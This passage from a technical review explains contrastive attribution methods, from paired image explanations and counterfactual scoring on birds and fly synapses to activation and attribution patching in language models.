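Misalignment cannot distort either map, because SCOUT never compares pixels across the photographs. The cardinal's map depends on the class "summer tanager" but would be the same for any photograph of a tanager. It therefore contrasts two possible classes for one input, and the second photograph is an illustration.

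Wang and Vasconcelos compared SCOUT with the region search of Goyal and colleagues on CUB. They counted a highlighted body part as correct if its labelled attributes, such as colour, differed enough between the species. With VGG-16 and species that are easily confused, precision was 0.64 for SCOUT and 0.56 for the region search. SCOUT processed 26.5 images per second, and the region search processed 0.02. Because the labels describe the birds, this test shows whether a method finds real differences between species, but a classifier may rely on other differences.

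SCOUT also has no step that makes the two highlighted regions show the same part. When Vandenhende and colleagues tested it with ResNet-50, its regions matched in 4.4% of cases, compared with 11.5% for the first swap of the original region search and 36.1% for the first swap of their own method.

### Teaching people to tell species apart

All three groups tested whether their explanations help people learn. Goyal and colleagues had 26 graduate students in machine learning practise on pairs of species and then classify new photographs from memory. Students who saw the swapped regions after each mistake later got 78.8% right, compared with 74.3% for those who saw an ordinary attribution map and 71.1% for those who were told only that their answer was wrong. The researchers reported confidence levels of 87% for the advantage over no explanation and only 51% for the advantage over the ordinary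 map, so the study doesn't establish that comparing two images teaches better than explaining one.

Wang and Vasconcelos reported a much larger effect for a single pair of warblers. Learners who saw only the regions that SCOUT highlighted, with the rest of each picture darkened, later scored 95%, compared with 77% for those who saw the whole pictures and 60% for those who saw random regions.

Vandenhende and colleagues ran a broader study, with 25 online workers and 155 pairs of species. On random photographs, workers got 80.5% right after learning from same-part explanations, 77.4% after SCOUT and 76.7% after the original region search. The scores were 82.1%, 62.8% and 64.3% when the researchers picked photographs for which their own method matched parts better than the others. This supports the idea that matching parts helps learners, but the smaller differences on random photographs are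 a better guide to what a user can expect. SCOUT's 77.4% also suggests that its 95% was partly due to the particular pair of warblers.

Good results in these studies show that an explanation points out a visible difference that people can use, but not that the classifier uses it. A good field guide, for example, would also teach people well without explaining any classifier.

### Comparing concepts instead of pixels

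Comparing concepts removes the need to match positions, because a network may respond to a spout wherever it appears. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) compares concepts in photographs of teapots and vases. For each teapot, it chooses the vase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the teapot's, so the two objects resemble each other in the features the network computes. It then ranks 512 internal features of the network by their contribution to each prediction, removes those that occur in both lists and reports the rest. This is a version of Lipton's difference condition, with internal features in place of an insect's legs and wings.

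The typical explanation still had about 17 entries when it included only the most relevant features, which together made up a quarter of the total relevance. Someone also has to name each entry, such as "spout". The explanations were sensitive to small changes in the picture. Rotating it by 10 degrees significantly changed the number of entries at three of the four levels of relevance, and adding noise changed it at all four. The paper compared only the lengths of the lists, so it doesn't show whether the concepts stayed the same. Removing the features that occur in both lists also loses information, because a shared feature may contribute far more to one prediction than to the other.

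Attributions can keep those amounts. Visser and colleagues, whose work on beagles and foxhounds explains one image at a time, describe each image by how strongly it shows ten concepts. Their method could be extended to two images by using one image's concepts as the baseline for the other's. They take the concepts from the network's penultimate layer. If the class scores are a linear function of that layer, as they are in many image classifiers, concept i contributes

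wᵢ × (uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b)),

where uᵢ is the strength of the concept in each image and wᵢ is its effect on the margin. Suppose "long ears" has strengths of 3 and 1 in two photographs and a weight of 2, while "white legs" has strengths of 1 and 2 and a weight of −1. The contributions are 4 and 1, and they add up to the 5-point gap in the margin. As with the first bank's linear model, subtracting two baseline maps would give the same answer.

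The ten concepts may leave out something the classifier uses. Visser and colleagues rebuild the network's internal representation from the concepts and warn that this loses information. For a pair of images, one can measure part of the loss by comparing the sum of the contributions with the actual gap in the margin. If the sum is 5 and the gap is 8, the concepts fail to account for 3 points. Even if the sum matches the gap, the concepts may be incomplete, because the effects of omitted features can cancel out.

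The choice of concepts can also favour one image. Visser and colleagues extract their concepts from images of the target class, so a set learned from beagles may have no concept for a feature that only foxhounds have. They suggest a shared set for all classes as future work.

Canizales and colleagues let the user choose the vocabulary and test concepts by erasing them. Besides the sufficient sets described earlier, they look for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the prediction. For some pictures of ships, erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed the network's prediction. Erasing the concepts that separate two photographs can therefore test whether the classifier depends on those concepts. The test is imperfect because erasing one concept can alter the strength of others. The prediction may also change to any other class, so a change alone does not explain why the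 second photograph received its label.

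## How well do paired maps find what separates two image classes?

If a generated partner differs from a photograph in little besides its class, the pixels that changed should include whatever separates the two classes. To test a map, one can copy the regions it highlights from the photograph into the partner and rerun the classifier. If the prediction returns to the photograph's class, those regions were enough to separate the two images. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) used this test in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* to score attribution methods with and without access to the partner.

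### Copying the highlighted pixels back

The procedure starts with a real image of class i and a second class j:

1. Translate the image into class j with a cycle-GAN, a network that learns to convert images of one class into another and back again.
2. Keep the pair only if the classifier gives the translated image a probability of at least 0.8 for class j.
3. Compute an attribution map, such as a direct comparison of the two images, and select the pixels above some threshold.
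4. Copy those pixels from the real image into the translated one, which gives a hybrid image.
5. Measure how much the probability of class i has risen, and repeat with other thresholds.

If m is 1 for the copied pixels and 0 for the rest, the hybrid is

x_H = m ∘ x_R + (1 − m) ∘ x_C,

where x_R is the real image and x_C its translation. The rise in probability is f_i(x_H) − f_i(x_C). Plotting it against the share of the image copied, from nothing to everything, gives a curve. The area under this curve is the DAC score, named after the initials of the paper's title. A high score means that copying a small region is enough to bring the prediction back.

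Suppose the classifier gives class i a probability of 0.9 for the real image and 0.1 for its translation. Two maps might lead to these rises in probability:

| Share of the image copied | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Second map | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

Both curves end at 0.8 because copying every pixel recreates the real image, so the highest score here is normally 0.8 rather than 1. A steady rise to 0.8 would score 0.4, so the second map is only slightly better than copying pixels without guidance. To show a user a single region, Eckstein and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises the share of pixels copied minus the rise in probability. For the first map, copying 10% gives 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, which is lower than the −0.3 from copying 50%.

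The cycle-GAN is trained without the classifier, unlike the generator in GANMEX. The pair therefore shows how the classes differ in the data, and the classifier affects the result only through the 0.8 filter and the attribution map.

### Scores on four datasets

Eckstein and colleagues tested the procedure on handwritten digits (MNIST), electron-microscope images of synapses in a fly's brain, and two synthetic sets of shapes. Images in the first synthetic set, Disc-A, contain one to six triangles, and the classifier has to determine whether the number is odd or even. Images in the second, Disc-B, contain two of three kinds of shape (triangles, squares and discs), and the class is the missing kind. The researchers designed both sets to expose weaknesses of ordinary attribution maps, since it is unclear what a map should highlight when the answer depends on a count or an absence.

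They ran five attribution methods in two versions. The ordinary version explains the real image alone, and the paired version is a direct comparison that uses the other image of the pair as its reference. Besides Integrated Gradients, the methods include DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. Input × gradient multiplies each pixel by the slope of the score. GradCAM computes a coarse map at a late layer of the network, and Guided GradCAM sharpens that map with gradients at the pixels. As controls, the researchers ranked pixels at random and by how much the translation had changed them. These are the DAC scores for VGG networks:

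| Method | MNIST | Synapses | Disc-A | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, paired | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT, ordinary | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients, paired | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Input × gradient, paired | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Input × gradient, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
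| GradCAM, paired | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GradCAM, ordinary | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Guided GradCAM, paired | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Guided GradCAM, ordinary | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Plain pixel difference | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The paired version beat the ordinary one in all 20 comparisons. Some of the ordinary maps did worse than random, including GradCAM on the synapses.

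### How much comes from the pair

The plain pixel difference uses the translated image but not the classifier's gradients or activations, so it shows what the pair achieves without attribution. It beat every ordinary method on every dataset. On MNIST it reached 0.84, the same as the best attribution method. The next table splits the improvement from the best ordinary method to the best paired method into two steps:

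| Dataset | Best ordinary method | Plain difference | Best paired method | Gain from the pair | Further gain from attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Synapses | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Disc-A | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Disc-B | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

On the digits and shapes, most or all of the improvement comes from having the pair. The cycle-GAN changes little besides the relevant stroke or shape, so a list of changed pixels is already a good explanation.

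On the synapse dataset, the estimated contribution of pairing depends on which ordinary method it is measured from. DeepLIFT scored 0.43 in its ordinary form and 0.79 in its paired form, while the plain difference scored 0.63. This suggests that the pair contributed 0.20 and attribution 0.16. But ordinary DeepLIFT was barely better than random on this dataset, and measured from the best ordinary method, the pair contributed only 0.02. The contribution of attribution stays at 0.16 in both comparisons, but it varies between paired methods. Paired Integrated Gradients beat the plain difference by 0.12, while the other three paired methods scored within 0.02 of the plain difference.

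Attribution helps when the translation changes many pixels that have little effect on the classifier's output. Suppose a translated microscope image is 30 grey levels brighter in the background and 8 levels brighter in the gap between two cells. If the class probability rises by 0.001 per level in the background and by 0.05 per level in the gap, the background contributes 0.03 and the gap contributes 0.40. The attribution map therefore ranks the gap above the background, reversing the order given by the plain difference.

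Eckstein and colleagues repeated the test with a second type of network, ResNet. The plain difference was the best method on MNIST, scoring 0.83, and tied for first on Disc-B with 0.98. Paired GradCAM fell to 0.44 on MNIST, slightly below random, so a good paired image does not make every attribution method work. On Disc-A, the ResNets did no better than chance at telling odd from even, so there was nothing to explain.

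### What the copying test favours

The ordinary methods had no access to the translated image, but their scores depended on copying pixels into it. Suppose a picture has three triangles and the cycle-GAN makes the number even by erasing one. An ordinary map that highlights all three is a reasonable explanation of "odd", since erasing any of them would change the answer. But the translated image still contains two of the triangles, so copying those two changes nothing and lowers the score by enlarging the copied region. The paired map assigns zero to those two and highlights the one that was erased.

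The DAC score therefore measures how well a map finds the influential differences between an image and one particular partner. Paired maps are built to find those differences, so the results are good evidence for using them for that purpose, but weaker evidence that ordinary maps misdescribe the classifier. A fairer test would let the ordinary methods use the partner image too, for example by subtracting the ordinary maps of the two images or by ignoring pixels that the translation left unchanged. Either change might bring their scores much closer to those of the paired maps, since the plain difference between the two images scored well without any attribution.

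Discarding failed translations also limits the results, because the remaining images may be those with the most obvious class differences. All the methods used the same pairs, so the filter does not obviously favour one of them. Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may bias the results and that the method does not suit applications that need an explanation for every image. They add that generators of this kind sometimes learn only some of the variation within a class. If two classes differed in two ways and the cycle-GAN had learned only one, no map computed from its images could show the other.

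Copying can also create images unlike any in the classifier's training data. A mask that cuts through a triangle leaves half a triangle in the hybrid, and the classifier's output for that image may reveal little about how it classifies whole triangles. Eckstein and colleagues fill small gaps in the mask and blur its edges to reduce such artefacts, so the copied region fades into its surroundings. The blur has a standard deviation of 11 pixels, about a twelfth of the width of a synapse image, so the copied region no longer exactly matches what the map selected.

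They argue that a generated partner causes fewer artefacts than the real photographs Goyal and colleagues used for their region swaps. That is plausible because the generated image lines up with the original, but the score does not separate the effect of a restored feature from the effect of a seam. Copying in the opposite direction would be a useful check. If a region matters, copying it from the translated image into the real one should push the prediction towards class j. A seam is unlikely to shift the prediction towards the expected class in both cases.

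The procedure also takes a lot of computing, because each pair of classes needs its own cycle-GAN, which took about five days to train on one graphics card. The 64 cycle-GANs in the experiments took about 320 days of computing, compared with 15 for all the attribution maps and masks. Covering every pair of the 200 bird species in CUB would require 19,900 cycle-GANs. The two classes must also look fairly similar, because a cycle-GAN is unlikely to turn a mouse into a tree meaningfully.

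### Synapses that experts cannot classify

At a synapse, one neuron signals to another by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter. The chemical helps determine whether the signal excites or inhibits the second neuron. Biologists have used electron microscope images to map the synapses of a whole fly brain, but human experts cannot reliably identify a fly synapse's neurotransmitter from these images.

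A neural network can identify a synapse's neurotransmitter from electron microscopy images. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained one to choose among six neurotransmitters, including acetylcholine, GABA and glutamate. They trained it on neurons whose neurotransmitter other researchers had already identified by staining or by measuring gene activity. The network was right for 87% of individual synapses, and for 94% of neurons when its predictions for all of a neuron's synapses were combined by vote. Accuracy stayed high when the training and test synapses came from different brain regions, so the network was probably not just detecting where in the brain a synapse was.

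This makes synapses a useful test for attribution. People tend to trust a map of a bird photograph if it highlights the beak, because they would look there themselves. Nobody has such expectations about fly neurotransmitters, so people can't trust a map just because it matches what they expected. Biologists can instead measure any visible difference the map suggests.

According to Eckstein and colleagues, ordinary attribution maps did not help here because they highlighted areas that were too large and varied too much to interpret. Image pairs made the comparison easier because the translated synapse keeps its orientation and surroundings. They even showed changes of less than one pixel in the diameter of vesicles, the small sacs that hold the neurotransmitter. Such changes would be almost impossible to see in two unrelated images.

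The researchers trained 15 cycle-GANs, one for each pair of neurotransmitters, and a 2D version of the classifier. They kept an image pair only if the classifier gave both images at least 0.8 for their respective classes. They then used paired DeepLIFT to find the smallest region that reversed the prediction, and inspected the 40 image pairs with the smallest regions for each pair of neurotransmitters. They counted a difference only if it appeared in both directions. For example, the cleft between the cells became brighter when the cycle-GAN turned GABA synapses into acetylcholine synapses, and darker when it did the reverse. The researchers found at least one distinguishing feature for every pair of neurotransmitters.

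### Measuring the differences in real images

A cycle-GAN can invent a difference, so the researchers also looked for the features in real images. Annotators who did not know the predicted neurotransmitter outlined the cleft, the vesicles and the T-bar, a T-shaped structure on the side that releases the neurotransmitter. They did this for 222 real synapses that use GABA, acetylcholine or glutamate. The measurements confirmed the differences that the pairs had suggested:

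| Feature | Difference in real images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Cleft | Brighter for acetylcholine than for GABA or glutamate | ≤ 0.0001 |
| Vesicles | Larger for glutamate than for GABA | ≤ 0.001 |
| T-bar | Darker for glutamate than for acetylcholine | ≤ 0.001 |

This is much stronger evidence of a real difference between the classes than a high DAC score, because it doesn't involve generated images or hybrids. But the measurements cover only three of the six neurotransmitters and come from a single fly's brain, so the differences may not hold in other animals or with other ways of preparing the tissue. The vesicle test also treated thousands of vesicles as independent, although many came from the same synapse. If vesicles in one synapse resemble each other for reasons other than their neurotransmitter, the p-value is too low.

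The features are also only part of what separates the classes. A simple statistical classifier given three of them reached a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on the three neurotransmitters. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers in each class, averaged across classes, so guessing would give about 0.33. The neural network did far better, so it uses other information in the images.

The measurements also do not prove that the network relies on these particular features. They show that clefts differ in brightness, and the copying test shows that a small region can reverse the prediction, but a region around the cleft also contains texture, edges and parts of neighbouring structures. A direct test would be to change only the brightness of the cleft in real images and run the network on them.

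### Later versions of the method

*Discriminative Attribution from Paired Images* (Eckstein, Bukhari and colleagues, 2022) extended the evaluation to six datasets. It reports that its method improved on similar approaches that use counterfactual images, and that it revealed previously unknown features of fly synapses.

The same laboratory then developed the method into a tool, *QuAC* (Quantitative Attribution with Counterfactuals; Funke Lab, 2024). *QuAC* again reports previously unknown visual differences between fly synapses, and adds a synthetic dataset of cells with different levels of protein aggregation. Because the researchers know how the classes in this dataset differ, they can check whether a highlighted difference is correct, which they cannot do with the copying test alone.

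For each image, QuAC returns a mask, a score and a counterfactual image that changes only a small area of the original. *Scoring attributions using QuAC*, from Funke Lab's documentation for the software, shows output for paired DeepLIFT and paired Integrated Gradients, the two methods that did best on synapses in 2021.

QuAC's developers also suggest using it to study wrong predictions. In the 2024 fly study, the network assigned dopamine to 99.9% of Kenyon cells, although these neurons release acetylcholine. Translating images of their synapses to look like typical acetylcholine synapses might show which features caused the error.

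### Small regions, complete maps and invisible changes

Some researchers use the plain difference as the explanation. *Counterfactual Explanation of Brain Activity Classifiers Using Image-To-Image Transfer* (2022) uses a generator to transform brain activity that a classifier correctly assigned to a movement task towards an emotion task. The paper interprets the areas that became more or less active as those that influenced the classifier. The synapse results are a reason for caution, because many changes in a translated image may have no effect on the prediction. Copying the changed areas back one at a time would show which of them affect the prediction.

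In medicine, a map that marks every abnormality can be more useful than one that marks the smallest region. Suppose a scan shows two lesions, either of which is enough for the classifier to detect a disease, and its healthy partner shows neither. Copying one lesion into the partner restores the prediction, so the smallest mask contains only one lesion. In *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, Murtaza (2026) objects to classifier-based maps because they highlight a minimal set of features, while a radiologist wants to see every abnormality. His method also uses a cyclically trained generator, and he tested it on synthetic images, tuberculosis and brain tumours. For his purpose, a plain difference that marks both lesions would be better than a paired map that marks one, even if the difference had a lower DAC score.

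The partner must also differ in ways a person can see. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) warn that standard gradient-based methods for altering an image tend to produce adversarial examples, in which imperceptible pixel changes reverse the prediction. A map of such a pair could correctly identify the influential pixels and still mean nothing to a viewer. Goldwasser and Hooker instead alter a compact internal representation of the image, which keeps the result realistic, and score how much each named attribute changed, such as a smile in a portrait. These scores don't measure how much each attribute affected the prediction, so they have the same weakness as a plain pixel difference.

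*DiffCAM* (Li, 2025) compares an image's internal features with those of a group of reference images and highlights what sets the image apart. It doesn't use a prediction, so it can be used on general-purpose networks that have no classes. But the DAC score depends on copying pixels back to restore a prediction, so testing DiffCAM's maps with it would require adding a classifier.

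## How can two prompts be compared inside a language model?

A language model reads a text, called the prompt, and computes a score for every token that could come next. After "The keys on the cabinet", a good model scores "are" above "is", and after "The key on the cabinet" it scores "is" above "are". An attribution map that compares the two prompts directly reveals little. The prompts differ only in their second word, so the map must attribute the whole change in the margin between the scores of "are" and "is" to that word. It does not show how the model uses that word to reach its prediction at the end.

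Researchers compare two prompts inside a model by comparing the activations, or internal numbers, that each prompt produces. Most language models are transformers, which consist of layers with two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and MLP blocks, which contain thousands of neurons, process the information at each position. Every component adds its output, a list of numbers, to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Running the model on both prompts gives two activations for each component, and one can serve as the baseline for the other.

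### Copying one activation into the other run

Activation patching measures a component's effect by experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record how the output has changed.
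4. Repeat this for every component of interest.

Suppose "are" scores 2 points higher than "is" on the plural prompt and 2 points lower on the singular one. If copying one head's activation from the plural run into the singular run raises this margin from −2 to 1, that head's effect is 3 points. Copying a component that has the same activation in both runs has no effect, just as a feature with the same value in both inputs gets zero in a direct comparison.

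The components' effects do not necessarily add up to the 4-point gap. Copying an early head's activation also changes what later heads compute, so the effects of several components can include the same points.

### A first-order estimate

Every copy requires another run of the model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 testable connections between components. In *Attribution Patching* (2023), Nanda introduced attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once.

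Let a be a component's activation in the run that receives the copy, and a′ its activation in the other run. Let M(a) be the margin as a function of this one activation, with later layers recomputed. The exact effect is M(a′) − M(a). If the change is small, M is close to a straight line, so

M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇M(a),

and the effect is approximately

(a′ − a) · ∇M(a).

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from the other. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the margin. One run on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Nanda estimates that this is 30,000 times faster than real patching for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in the larger GPT-2 XL. He recommends using the method to find candidates, then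 checking them with real patching.

### When a unit is saturated

The estimate fails when the margin stops responding to an activation. Suppose the margin rises with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, and is flat from there on:

M(a) = 4 × min(a, 1) − 2.

The activation is 0 in the singular run and 3 in the plural run, which gives the margins of −2 and 2.

| Method | Copy from plural into singular | Copy from singular into plural |
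|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | +4 | −4 |
| Attribution patching | +12 | 0 |
| Gradient averaged between the runs | +4 | −4 |

In the singular run the gradient is 4, and multiplying it by the difference of 3 gives an estimate of 12, three times the true effect. In the plural run the neuron is saturated and the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0.

Averaging the gradient over all activations from 0 to 3 solves the problem. The gradient is 4 for the first third of the way and 0 for the rest, so its average is 4/3. Multiplying by the change in activation gives 3 × 4/3 = 4. This is Integrated Gradients with the other run as the baseline. When only one component changes, its attribution equals M(a′) − M(a) by completeness, the same difference that activation patching measures.

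Computing a separate path for each component takes a lot of compute, so Hanna and colleagues use one path for all of them. They blend the token embeddings (the numbers that represent the words) of the two prompts, run the model on five blends, and average the gradients for every connection. They then multiply each average by the difference between the activations on the two original prompts. For the embeddings, this is ordinary Integrated Gradients with one prompt as the baseline for the other. For a deeper component, it only approximates patching, because the embeddings move in a straight line but the component's activation may not, and the rest of the network changes too.

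The averaging made a large difference for subject–verb agreement. Hanna and colleagues used each method's estimates to select a circuit, a small set of connections meant to account for the model's behaviour. They then replaced the activations on all other connections with those from the contrasting prompt, and considered the circuit faithful if the original behaviour remained. Circuits selected with plain attribution patching failed this test completely until they had 1,000 connections. This was partly because the method missed the connection from the word embeddings to the first MLP block, which the averaged version ranked highly.

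### Why the two directions can disagree

In the saturation example, activation patching gave +4 in one direction and −4 in the other. The two effects can differ in size when several components differ between the runs. For example, two heads in the same layer might each have an activation of 0 in the singular run and 1 in the plural run. The margin is again −2 for the singular prompt and 2 for the plural one, but raising it from −2 to 2 may require an activation of 1 in both heads or in only one of them.

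| What raises the margin | Copy head 1 from plural into singular | Copy head 1 from singular into plural | Shapley value of head 1, singular run as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads together | 0 | −4 | +2 |
| Either head alone | +4 | 0 | +2 |

If the margin depends on both heads, restoring one in the singular run has no effect, but removing one from the plural run breaks the behaviour. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back and removing one leaves it intact. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat copying an activation into the contrasting run as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction as a test of whether it is necessary.

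Complete Shapley maps for the two directions have equal values with opposite signs, because they average over every order in which the components can be switched. Activation patching measures only the first switch in each direction. Switching a component first when going from plural to singular is the reverse of switching it last when going from singular to plural, so the two experiments measure different steps. With two components, these are the only steps, and averaging the two effects, after reversing the sign of one, gives the Shapley value of 2. With more components, this average omits the effects of switching a component after some of the others but before the rest.

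Real models include cases where either head is enough. In one much-studied prompt, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to somebody, and the model has to predict the recipient's name. Certain heads in GPT-2 small raise the score of "Mary". If researchers disable them, backup heads that previously did not raise the score partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A head that contributes 2 points would then appear to contribute only 0.6. Copying several heads at once, or also patching in the other direction, can reveal effects that the backups would otherwise mask.

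### Choosing the second prompt

Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the prompts, so the contrast prompt determines what the comparison can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation locates where the model represents the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. Neither comparison would reveal a component that responds to both prompts as factual statements about a place. Likewise, comparing prompts that differ only in "key" and "keys" cannot show why the model expects a verb at all.

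Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring a model. To confirm a hypothesis about a circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis covers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, that the contrast prompt largely defines the task. In the sentence about Mary and John, replacing a name with a random one tests how the model ranks the correct name above an arbitrary one, not how it distinguishes Mary from John.

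The margin is usually the best score to track because components that raise "is" and "are" equally don't change it. It can still mislead because "is" starts with a high score in the singular run, so a copy that merely disrupts the model may lower that score and raise the margin without raising the score for "are". Checking both scores separately reveals this.

When two prompts differ in length, matching words can fall at different positions. "The key on the cabinet" and "The old keys on the cabinet" have different words at every position from the second on. Even a one-word change can shift positions, because some models split a word or number into several tokens. Mueller and colleagues use only names that are a single token in every model they test. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) adds padding tokens to make two texts equally long. Padding makes copying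 possible but doesn't ensure that matching words share a position. Another option is to match tokens by role, such as the subject noun or the last token, regardless of position.

### How close the estimates come to real patching

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects of connections and found an R² of only 0.27, with estimates about twice as large as the real effects. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 on all six of their tasks when they averaged gradients, and lower correlations when they did not. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. They modified the method to correct both, and also provided a bound on the probability that important components remain undetected.

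One suspected cause was layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before components read it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed it from GPT-2 small, and the estimates for the residual stream became no more accurate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network, downstream of the component. They add the next term of the approximation,

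½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a),

where H contains the second derivatives of the score. Splitting the change into several steps and correcting each one works better still.

Across 14 combinations of model and task, attribution patching's average error for the five heads with the largest real effects varied from 7% to 69% of the range of real effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Gradient averaged over 10 points | Second-order correction, 5 steps |
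|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object (Mary and John) | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | too slow | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 63.9% | 64.4% |

Both corrections nearly remove the error on indirect objects but barely reduce it on factual recall. Both should approach the result of real patching as the number of steps grows. They leave almost the same error on factual recall, which suggests that they have converged and that the remaining error has another source, perhaps a mismatch between what the estimates and the reference experiment measure.

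Errors of this size can change which components look important. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its real effect on the indirect-object task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order correction moved the head up to 12th. A correction computed at a single point can still fail. In the saturation example, the margin is flat around the plural run, so its second derivative is also zero there.

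The estimates are much better for some tasks, including subject–verb agreement. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) studied individual neurons in Gemma-2-9B. For subject–verb agreement, really patching the 32 neurons with the largest estimates in each layer was enough to bring the total error down to 1% of the total effect, while factual recall required 5,664. They also found that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They measured a small sample exactly and shifted the other estimates by the sample's median error. Across three models and three tasks, this made the average error 11% to 26% lower than spending the same computing time on checking the largest estimates.

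Attribution patching can be accurate in one model and inaccurate in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In GR00T N1.7, its estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the results of real patching. In π0.5, changing the direction named in an instruction had a negative effect in real patching, but attribution patching estimated that this change had the largest positive effect of all those tested.

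Even perfect estimates of each connection's effect may not identify the best circuit. Mueller and colleagues scored circuits by how far their behaviour differs from the full model's, so 0 is best. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5, exact patching of each connection scored 0.49, attribution patching 0.15 and the averaged version 0.02. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may explain part of the gap. But exact patching also tests each connection alone, and removing many together can have quite a different effect.

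### Which internal features do two prompts share?

Researchers use patching to find what separates two prompts. To find what the prompts have in common, they can list the internal features active in each and measure the overlap. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to re-express a model's activations as a large number of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "opposites". The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, which is the number of features active in both prompts divided by the number active in at least one. If one prompt activates 60 features, another activates 50, and 30 features are active in both, the overlap is 30/80, or 0.375.

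Anthropic used this measure in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The researchers had paragraphs on many topics translated into French and Chinese, then compared the features that each version activated in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because any two texts share some features, they also compared unrelated paragraphs in the same pairs of languages as a control. Translations overlapped most in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly language-specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

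The overlap also grows with the length of the text, which could mean that features unrelated to meaning inflate it. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested this by comparing single sentences from English paragraphs and their French translations. Last sentences overlapped more than first sentences, whereas in unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less. Overlap unrelated to meaning should not depend on a sentence's place in the paragraph, so they conclude that the model builds a fuller representation as it processes the text. They present this as a preliminary result.

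Some shared features have little to do with meaning. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the features most consistently active across six languages just before a model gave its answer. Several responded to full stops and colons, and others to the start of a reasoning step. Comparing the prompts with unrelated texts in the same format would help separate these features from those that represent the content.

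An active feature may also contribute nothing to the answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified attribution graphs for all three. A shared-evidence map should therefore combine the features' contributions, for instance with the sign-checked minimum, and not just count active features.

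Overlap between influential components can also be uninformative. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks for each of 1,000 prompts per task. Typically, 89% of a prompt's selection belonged to a core that recurred in at least half of the prompts for that task. However, the cores of different tasks also overlapped by 0.56 on average, and disabling a task's own core harmed performance on that task barely more than disabling another task's core. Individual neurons were much more specific to a task, but only about 4% of a prompt's selection recurred in at least half of the prompts. Changing the attribution method altered the core even more than changing the task, since the cores that two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Using a different method for each of two prompts would therefore make them look less alike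 than two unrelated tasks analyzed with the same method.

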